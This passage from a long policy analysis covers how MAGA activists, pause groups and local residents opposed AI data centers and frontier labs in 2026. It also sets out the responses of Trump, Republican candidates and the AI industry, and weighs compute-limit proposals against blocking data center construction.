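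Chips and algorithms are also hard to separate because some improvements work only at a large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ training operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. A lab that couldn't expand might miss some of these gains. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the effect to be small for AI systems that improve their own software, given how companies probably measure progress.

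A slowdown that grows over time would matter far more than the loss of a fixed share of compute. Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by how long people need to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this measure. Using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, they projected that agents would succeed at month-long tasks half of the time by 2033 instead of 2029.

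To halve the growth rate by blocking permits, opponents would have to stop half of all new capacity after 18 months and three-quarters after three years. Scattered victories in rural counties fall far short of that. The model also assumes that AI systems could not accelerate their own development without more hardware, though many opponents of superintelligence worry most that they could.

### What a delay would be worth

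If American labs alone slowed down, Chinese labs might catch up. Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must keep their lead over China, and called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. On that view, blocking American data centers would help the Chinese government.

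The danger is real for a long American pause but smaller for a delay of a few months. China is short of chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese labs also learn from American ones, so they would slow down too if American labs did. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that stops completely. These numbers are hypothetical, not estimates for the United States and China, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

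The extra time would reduce the risk only if people used it well. In Gan's scenario, three months of safety research at the normal rate lowers the hazard at every later level of capability by about 23%. But some of that research needs chips, and refusing a data center permit would leave everyone with fewer, including safety teams. A lab under pressure might cut safety research first.

### The best case for blocking data centers

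Still, the tactic has some advantages that its critics tend to overlook. Very large sites are few, easy to find and take years to build. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. To remove a fifth of future capacity, opponents would have to win against a few dozen campuses rather than in 3,000 counties. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

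Power is scarce too, and companies can't fix that just by buying more land. Uptime Intelligence reports that the developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build their own power supplies, separate from the grid. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but gas turbines need their own permits and make noise, which gives neighbors more to oppose.

Delay is expensive even when the company wins. Capacity like that Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX would lose up to $7.5 billion in rent, at the same price, if it opened six months late. The five biggest American builders can't easily absorb such losses. Epoch AI projected that their investment spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders start to treat local opposition as a normal risk, they will charge more for every project, including those nobody protests. Higher borrowing costs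 could reduce construction more than the refusals themselves, though they would also favor the richest companies.

Agreements to pause AI research could also last longer if the countries involved built data centers more slowly. If two countries stop developing better models but keep building data centers, each year it becomes easier for one of them to break the agreement and race ahead. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch the paused leader falls from 12 months to less than six after two years, purely because the follower has more compute, and the agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. American counties can't slow construction in both countries by themselves, but the benefit of doing so is a good reason for a treaty on superintelligence to cover data centers.

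The most important advantage of targeting data centers is that residents have legal ways to oppose them. They can speak at a hearing, vote out the supervisors who approved a project, or go to court, which worked in Imperial. They have no comparable rights over a training run, so the data center may be the only part of developing superintelligence that a citizen without influence in Washington can legally obstruct.

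### Limits on the models themselves

Limiting the compute used for AI research would affect that research directly, without anyone having to block a data center. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs move chips from research on stronger models to serving customers. Each lab would log and classify every job its chips run and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

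With Tadepalli's exponent, that cut would slow software progress by about 40%. Opponents would have to eliminate 70% of the lab's chips to reduce research compute as much by refusing permits, assuming the lab spread the loss evenly. A direct limit is also easier to reverse if the safety problems are solved, and it lets people keep the medical and other uses of AI that many activists say they want.

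Kaplan was responding to another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pretraining loss would track ability better than a data center's electricity use does. But it doesn't account for later training on conversations and tasks, so a lab could obey the limit and still produce a much more capable agent.

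Efficiency gains also weaken some direct limits. If a law banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the sixfold yearly gains continued, a lab could match a 10²⁶-operation model a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor ever more hardware to detect such runs. After Kaplan's figures came out, backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting chips (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

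Companies would also look for loopholes, such as calling an experiment a safety project when its real purpose was to build a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose counting doubtful work as capabilities research in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but nobody has yet tested such a system on an uncooperative lab.

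Approval before release, which Humans First requested in May, is simpler to enforce but does not restrict training or internal use. All of these measures need either the labs' consent or a law, and Congress has not passed the bills before it. A county could try to combine the two approaches by granting a permit only if the developer discloses what its chips will be used for. Courts might well reject that, because a county's zoning powers cover noise, water and land use, and would be hard to extend to the design of an algorithm.

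## How Trump, the Republican Party and the AI industry responded

On August 31, 2026, twelve days before the Humans First bus left Texas, Trump wrote on Truth Social that towns should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". He said towns that would rather be rich, with much lower taxes and "jobs all over the place", should "let Data Reign". He added that plenty of other places wanted data centers and that China "could not be happier" about the movement against them. He warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame."

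The warning about China is hard to reconcile with the claim that projects will go elsewhere. If another American town takes a project, the town that refused it loses the tax revenue but the country keeps the computing power, so China gains only if companies start to run out of willing towns.

According to a Politico analysis cited in The Week's *Why is Trump defending data centers?*, Trump knew that data centers polled badly but saw them as one of the few sources of investment in a weak economy. He had sounded more relaxed on August 21, when he told reporters, "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says it’s ‘OK with me’ if Republicans disagree with him* (2026).

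### How his supporters took it

Some of Trump's followers objected on his own network. A user called Ultra MAGA Prayer Warrior replied that AI was evil and that the world would regret it. Another objected only to higher electricity bills and falling water supplies, not to data centers themselves. A third thanked Trump for all he had done and begged him to listen, because he was losing "staunch supporters" over the issue. These replies come from Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers*, which is openly hostile to Trump and presumably quotes the ones that best support its case.

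In a Fox News survey from July, 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their area, including 60% of Republicans. Republicans who identify with MAGA were the most favorable group, with 46% wanting one nearby, according to Mediaite's *‘I Guess I’m Backwards and Poor’*. Kremer's activists therefore spoke for a large part of Trump's base, but probably not for most of it.

Vice President JD Vance, who was in Michigan on the day of the post, took a softer line. He attributed about 99% of the backlash to places where data centers had raised electricity bills, and said their owners should put power into the grid instead of taking it out. Vance also told reporters that Trump had said companies must build power plants along with their data centers, but the post contains no such statement. Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host in Georgia, praised Vance's approach and said Trump had defended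 data centers "in the least helpful way possible".

### Republicans in close races

Republican candidates had begun to change their position on data centers before Trump's post. *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) described politicians who had cheered the AI boom but now called for "guardrails" and an end to the industry's tax breaks, though usually not for a moratorium. The party allowed this, and one official told the Washington Examiner that the White House had its message but that candidates should do what was best for their community (*GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*).

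Several Republicans went further than calling for guardrails. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year pause on new data centers. Stacy Garrity, the candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted an indefinite one. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate, both pushed for a pause, although Abbott had earlier offered the industry tax incentives. NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*, which collected these cases, found that most elected Republicans still supported the construction. Those who broke with the party were mainly candidates who might lose their elections.

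Some of these promises required little action. Rogers, for example, could support a pause in Michigan without having to refuse any project, because senators do not issue building permits there. Abbott's change matters more because he was already governing the state with the second most data centers in the country.

Democrats immediately used Trump's words against their Republican opponents. Abdul El-Sayed, who was running against Rogers, wrote that the post was Rogers's real position and that Rogers had up to $2.6 million invested in companies profiting from the boom. Fortune (2026) reported that in Nevada, Aaron Ford had already used an earlier Trump statement to say that Governor Joe Lombardo and the president were in "lockstep on data centers".

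Republicans worried most about Ohio. The party's Senate campaign committee warned in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026). Senator Jon Husted had courted the industry as lieutenant governor, and Sherrod Brown, his Democratic challenger, spent millions on advertisements about it.

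Republicans also attacked Democrats over data centers. Tom Tiffany, the candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Garrity's first television advertisement criticized a $20 billion Amazon project that Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had promoted. *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by August Shapiro had ended fast-track permits for data centers and required local approval. So both candidates in Pennsylvania were moving toward what Humans First wanted before its bus set out.

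In Congress, Tim Burchett of Tennessee joked, "I guess I'm backwards and poor", and suggested putting data centers on military bases. Rob Bresnahan, who held a Pennsylvania swing seat, had written a bill called the Local Control Protections Act. Thomas Massie of Kentucky mocked Trump's post as an order for MAGA to support every data center, "no questions asked". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, looked for a position between Trump and the voters, according to Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers*. The Republican strategist Doug Heye agreed with Trump about AI, though not with his wording, and expected the president's low approval ratings to harm the party more than the quarrel would.

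Republican primaries in Utah gave mixed evidence on whether voters would punish politicians for supporting data centers. Two Box Elder County commissioners who had voted for the Stratos data center in May lost their primaries, according to The Daily Signal's *Are Republicans Souring on Data Centers?* But Congressman Blake Moore, who had no vote on the project, beat a challenger who accused him of supporting it, by roughly 57% to 43%.

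Kremer's position was unusual because she represents Georgia on the party's governing body and was campaigning against the president's policy in the states that would decide the midterms. She was also harsher than the candidates. "All they care about is power and control and money," she told The Washington Post about the technology leaders allied with Trump, a remark that Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* repeats. Talcott expected her bus to make things harder for Republicans in tight races, but it could also help candidates like Garrity by showing that a conservative could oppose data centers and stay loyal to Trump.

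Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had left Congress by then, no longer tried to stay loyal to Trump. She supports Humans First, according to The New Republic, and answered Trump's post by wishing him luck in the midterms "now that MAGA means mass data centers", surveillance and war with Iran. She had already objected when Trump, in a plan for a rapid buildout of data centers, threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI, The Daily Beast reported.

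### Preemption of state AI laws

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also wanted states to write their own rules. His "AI Bill of Rights", which included the limits on children's chatbots that Humans First supported, passed the state senate in early 2026. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state house, refused to hold a vote on it. Spitfire News reports that Kremer led activists to Perez's office because of this refusal.

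DeSantis also favors restrictions on data centers. An academic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* said that DeSantis might want to distance himself from Trump for a future campaign, but that the policy was also popular. It does seem popular, since Byron Donalds, whom Trump had endorsed to succeed DeSantis, also promised in advertisements to "protect Florida families and communities from data centers", according to E&E News' *The right rises against data centers*.

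The national fight was about whether states like Florida could pass such laws at all. Congress can override state AI laws by statute because federal law outranks state law. Republicans tried to put a ban on those laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill in 2025, but the Senate removed it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were trying again by November. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who has advised Trump, worked behind the scenes to kill legislation favorable to the AI industry and clashed with David Sacks that month, according to *MAGA Republicans fume as Trump 'gives away the farm to Big Tech'* in AlterNet, a left-wing site.

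Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold a grant, but the state's law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or the legislature repeals it.

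Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the next year of the dispute. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The draft relied on a different legal theory, under which federal law can override a conflicting state law even if Congress never said so, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. Courts recognize this kind of implied preemption, but they decide whether a conflict exists, and a policy statement does not bind them. EPIC told the FTC that it lacked the authority to override state AI laws.

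Colorado had already replaced its law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a new version based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the law before and had other reasons to rewrite it, but the episode suggests that the administration could get states to change their laws without winning in court.

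Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise draft on June 4 that would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the biggest AI developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

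The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. In November, after Democrats won the House in the midterms, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go beyond it. For example, if federal law gave a company three days to report a dangerous incident, a state could require the report within one day, which an ordinary preemption clause could forbid.

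This dispute was mostly about AI models, not data centers. In his December order, Trump told officials to leave state rules on data center infrastructure out of the law they were drafting, except for general permitting reforms. A bill by Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, was more relevant to the residents' fights because it would have limited federal lawsuits against data center permits. The House Judiciary Committee postponed work on the bill in May, the same week Massie announced he would vote against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

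### The June order and the export controls

Trump was also under pressure over the most advanced models. In May he had postponed an executive order on testing them after Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The version he signed in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

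On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Export controls let the department require a license before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. A company can't easily tell which users of an online model are foreigners, so a restriction on foreign access can amount to a ban. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

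Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Sacks had warned in May that voluntary vetting would turn into one, and by Lawfare's account it did so within about a month. The signers of the Humans First letter had requested a different system, with mandatory testing and approval before release, whereas the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had released its models. A licensing law would also normally tell companies what they must prove and let them appeal. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so the public could not judge whether the administration was stopping dangerous models or just models from companies it disliked.

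### "Super Intelligence"

In the fall Trump began to use "super intelligence", the activists' most alarming word, as a term of praise. He told the United Nations on September 22 that American documents would use it for AI, and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrict it, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed an executive order, binding only on federal agencies, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that, in the week of the San Francisco protests, Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

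Three days after the midterms, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and promised to work with states that want "to become RICH by having them". He added that only "foolish leadership" would refuse. The word "them" makes sense only if Trump meant data centers. Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026) also reads the post as support for more AI infrastructure, while *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) treats it as a defense of AI in general. On November 28, Trump complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal never used his name for AI, which he considered far more accurate: "It's SUPER, not Artificial!"

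None of these posts mentions machines that exceed people at nearly all mental tasks, so they do not show that Trump wants to build superintelligence in that sense. The renaming still makes things harder for people who want to ban such machines. A voter who hears that the activists oppose superintelligence may now think they oppose every chatbot, because the government uses the word for all of them.

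### How much MAGA pressure counted

The timing offers some support for the idea that the activists influenced Trump's policy on advanced models. In May, as his officials were backing away from a power to refuse approval, more than 60 of his loyalists called for that power. A month later the government forced two models off the market. Trump also signed an order on testing after his friends in the technology industry had persuaded him to drop an earlier one. Steve Bannon and the pastors who signed the letter represent voters Trump needs.

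But there is more evidence against the idea that the loyalists influenced Trump. When they wrote to him, he was already considering an order on testing because of Anthropic's model Mythos. The order then became weaker, as Sacks and Musk wanted. The export controls affected one company, and concern about national security explains them at least as well as pressure from activists does. Trump's later statements are also hard to explain if the loyalists had won him over. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for a slower pace, outside audits and international guardrails, Trump said that a president with a "high IQ" was the only guardrail needed (TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*).

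MAGA populists had more success blocking legislation in Congress, where a few votes can hold up a bill, as the trouble over state preemption and Baumgartner's bill showed. They also made it politically safer for Republican candidates to disagree with the president. Trump could not run for president again, so he had less to fear from angry local voters than those candidates did.

### The industry's campaign

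The AI industry was slow to react. By August it feared that Trump's support could not save it from the revolt, according to a Politico report summarized in Raw Story's *Trump-backed industry 'completely blindsided' by growing revolt* (2026). When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a yearlong moratorium in July, the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told reporters that the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. Caleb Max, another lobbyist, called the polling "devastating" and said the numbers would get worse unless companies started to solve the problem.

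Companies and investors then began to spend money on persuasion. Build American AI, an advocacy group, prepared a $50 million campaign to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *Let data reign*. The group has links to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs politicians friendly to AI. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The founding backers of Leading the Future in 2025 included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen advised the president on science while his firm was funding the super PAC.

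AI companies had already spent millions against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan who supports regulation and once worked for Palantir. Spitfire News reported in March that one of Palantir's founders was helping to pay for the advertisements, which accused Bores of profiting from surveillance technology that Palantir sold to the immigration police.

The industry's most useful promise came from large technology firms, which pledged to supply their own power for new data centers. Trump has often cited this pledge. Residents would be better protected if a state regulator wrote it into a utility's rates, since a company can drop a pledge when power becomes expensive.

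Others blamed China. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Utah project, claimed China was behind the protests and then admitted he had no evidence, according to Gizmodo. Two Utah groups sued him for defamation. Musk's platform X said in late August that it had found a large network of Chinese bots posting against data centers. But even Abbott conceded that propaganda was not why most Americans opposed the centers.

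Company leaders spoke more carefully. At a G20 event in North Carolina in early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world would need much more infrastructure even with great gains in efficiency, unless people wanted AI to be expensive. Hundreds of protesters stood outside. Amodei had acknowledged in August that the industry faced a crisis of trust, and thought it would need a breakthrough such as curing cancer to win the public back, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*. Such a breakthrough would not lower electricity bills, and few residents at planning meetings had complained that AI was useless.

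Bannon agreed that the companies were responsible for repairing their reputation (Mitchell 2026, *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*). None of the five companies that Humans First visited in October appears to have replied publicly to the protests.

### The economic case for data centers

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, made a better case for data centers than Trump's post did, in a post on X that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others shared. Baker accepted some of the opponents' demands, agreeing that new data centers should have to use recycled water or closed-loop cooling and pay special rates that cover the power plants and lines they need.

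For an individual town, the best argument for a data center is tax revenue. The county can tax the center's expensive equipment every year, and because the center employs few people, it adds little demand for schools and roads. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the property tax base. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, has lowered its residential property tax rate every year for a decade.

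The argument is weaker for a state. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax to attract projects, and at least ten lose more than $100 million a year as a result. Baker thinks property taxes can outweigh this loss. They may, but the county usually collects the property tax while the state gives up the sales tax, so a project can benefit its host town at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere in the state.

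Data centers create jobs, but most are temporary. A $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 people at the height of construction and will keep about 300, or one for every $33 million spent. In Virginia, researchers found one permanent job for every $54 million. Gioino compares this with an average of 17 jobs for every million dollars invested across the economy, but that average probably includes jobs at suppliers and other indirect effects, which would make the true gap smaller. More than 3,000 data centers are planned or under way, so if companies keep building, an electrician can move from one site to the next for years. Fortune (2026) reported that this is why some union leaders who normally back Democrats side with Trump on this issue.

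The main benefit to the country is growth. Investment in computing infrastructure for AI reached about 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that information-processing equipment accounted for 39% of GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. These figures overstate what Americans gain, because much of the money buys chips and servers from abroad, and GDP does not count imports. Even so, suddenly stopping construction would hurt many people outside the industry, including anyone with a pension invested in stocks.

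The activists' best reply is that data centers raise electricity bills. American power bills have risen 40% since 2021, and data centers caused about half of the growth in electricity demand last year. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, links data centers to $23 billion in higher costs for customers through 2028. That is roughly $340 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

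Much of this increase comes from an auction. PJM pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year, and it pays them all the price of the most expensive plant it needs. When data centers add demand faster than companies add plants, the price rises for the whole region. A special rate that makes a data center pay for its own power line does not prevent this, but a new power plant can. Because the price is regional, residents of a county that refuses a data center may still pay higher bills if another county on the same grid accepts it. The residents' complaint about prices is therefore a good argument for state or regional rules, but a weaker one for refusing a particular data center.

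Opponents also doubt the promise of jobs. Melisande Timblin, who protested outside the G20 event, called it "a big lie" because the jobs last only as long as the construction. Others object that the industry offers a town a few hundred jobs while building machines that may replace many more workers. In July, Microsoft laid off nearly 5,000 people while it kept spending billions on data centers, and nearly 200 economists and researchers warned that AI could displace workers on a large scale within a decade. Lower property taxes would do little to make up for a family's lost income, though mass job losses from AI had not appeared by September.

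Money does not resolve every objection. John Montavon, a former teacher at the same protest, was not against technology and thought people could use AI for good or ill, but he questioned whether the executives inside the hotel should be the ones to decide.

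## How far MAGA activists work with other opponents of AI

Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and Stop AI were protesting at San Francisco's AI companies before the Humans First bus arrived. All three mainly fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their clearest link to Humans First dates from March 2026, when the organizer of a Stop the AI Race march listed people from Humans First among the participants. Humans First still had a left-wing coalition at the time. MAGA activists and the left have worked together mostly in local disputes over data centers and on joint statements about superintelligence.

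### Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and Stop AI

According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI" and now has local chapters around the world. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Steve Bannon signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organization that holds legal demonstrations and lobbies Congress.

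Stop AI came out of a dispute over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to commit civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They started Stop AI in 2024 and took part in protests against OpenAI. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and was jailed in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

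Stop the AI Race organizes marches that bring several groups together. Two days before its March 21 march, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, the AI professor David Krueger and representatives of PauseAI and Humans First. Futurism reported nearly 200 people outside Anthropic, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" for a local television station. The higher figure is plausible given how many had signed up.

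*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), a participant's account, puts the crowd at the July 11 march in the "low hundreds". Trazzi had announced 13 groups. He also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who joked that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy" and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". So opponents of data centers were marching on the labs three months before the bus arrived.

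Only about two dozen people came to the September 17 march, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Trazzi had announced it just two days earlier and held it on a Thursday morning, while the larger marches took place on Saturdays.

### The conditional pause

In March and July the marchers' main demand was that the head of every major lab publicly promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. This condition addresses the labs' usual excuse, that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to its rivals. Stop The AI Race (2026) points out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that he was open to such a pause. Activists had already demanded it outside DeepMind in September 2025.

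The promises would not start a pause by themselves. Suppose labs A and B each promise to stop if the other does. Both could keep training without breaking their word, because neither lab's condition would have been met. They would still have to agree on a date and on inspectors. But the promises would make those talks easier, and a lab that refused to make one could blame its competitors less convincingly.

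Anthropic came close to agreeing in June, when, according to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause on the condition that several well-funded labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. Sloan quotes an Anthropic Institute statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi objected that expecting to pause is not a commitment to pause. He is right, but the lack of inspections matters more than the wording, because the statement also makes a pause depend on verification systems that nobody has built yet.

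In an August letter published on his Senate office's website, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont reminded the labs that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. As Sanders quotes them, neither promise depended on what competitors did. Trazzi organized the March protest after Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy.

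The demand changed during the year. In July, Trazzi added China to those who would have to stop. In September he asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city, arguing that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves called for government intervention and Washington had not responded. This demand was weaker because a city order would have stopped two labs but left Google in Mountain View and every lab in China free to continue, a problem the original demand avoided.

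By October, activists were turning to Congress. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a rally outside OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest that called for better regulation and a freeze on rapid AI development. A Greek news report, Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), also covers the weekend rally. Organizers announced marches in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris for November 14. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* says the Paris marchers planned to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one and ask Trump and Xi Jinping to end the AI arms race. The two presidents were due to meet in China a few days later.

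### The arrests on the day Anthropic went public

On November 19, Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). They included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from the company in September. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens of protesters sat or stood in the entrance around noon, and that private guards could not persuade them to leave.

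In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reports seeing police handcuff at least four people, including Reichstadter, by 2:30 p.m. Demonstrators from Stop AI stayed outside after the arrests. The police said they would give the four a ticket and a court date and release them.

The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than a pause on all frontier models. They wanted Anthropic to stop even if its rivals did not. The company itself had given them some of their best material. Pho reports that Anthropic's paperwork for the offering included a warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

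Police in New York also arrested at least four people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that these protesters had other reasons. The group Stop Funding Billionaires feared that index funds would buy Anthropic's shares with workers' retirement savings and leave the workers with the losses if the AI boom collapsed. Others objected to Anthropic's part in domestic surveillance and in the war on Iran.

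In San Francisco, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic a few days later and reached his tenth day on December 2. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) argues that few AI safety advocates are open to drastic tactics, despite how urgent they say the danger is.

### Comparison with Humans First

The table shows how the groups differ.

| | Stop the AI Race and PauseAI | Stop AI | Humans First |
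|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | AI researchers, former tech workers, some opponents of data centers | A smaller group based in San Francisco | Conservative organizers, and residents of all parties |
| Main demands | A pause by all labs, later a deal between governments | An end to the race, lately a ban on recursive self-improvement | Local control of data centers, approval of dangerous models before release |
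| Main reasons | Extinction and loss of control | Extinction and loss of control | Bills, water, secrecy and the power of tech companies, sometimes extinction |
| Tactics | Legal marches and lobbying | Blocking entrances and other civil disobedience | Rallies, a bus tour, letters to Trump |

These demands do not conflict, but they barely overlap. Local control would hardly slow the labs, and a resident of Imperial or Kenilworth would gain little from a conditional pause. Sloan cites an argument by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the AI that already exists. If Clark is right, companies would still want many data centers after a pause.

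The groups also recruit people differently. Sloan joined the July march because it made a specific demand that companies could conceivably meet, and would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. Humans First rallies attract anyone who dislikes the local data center, so the group can reach people who would never march for a pause, but it can say less about what attendees believe.

### Sanders and Bannon

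Right and left agree most clearly on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026, calls for a ban on developing it. About 90 people had met at a New Orleans hotel in January to prepare the declaration, and the guest list was secret. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), an article on a little-known website, lists Bannon among the signers with Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also names the union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

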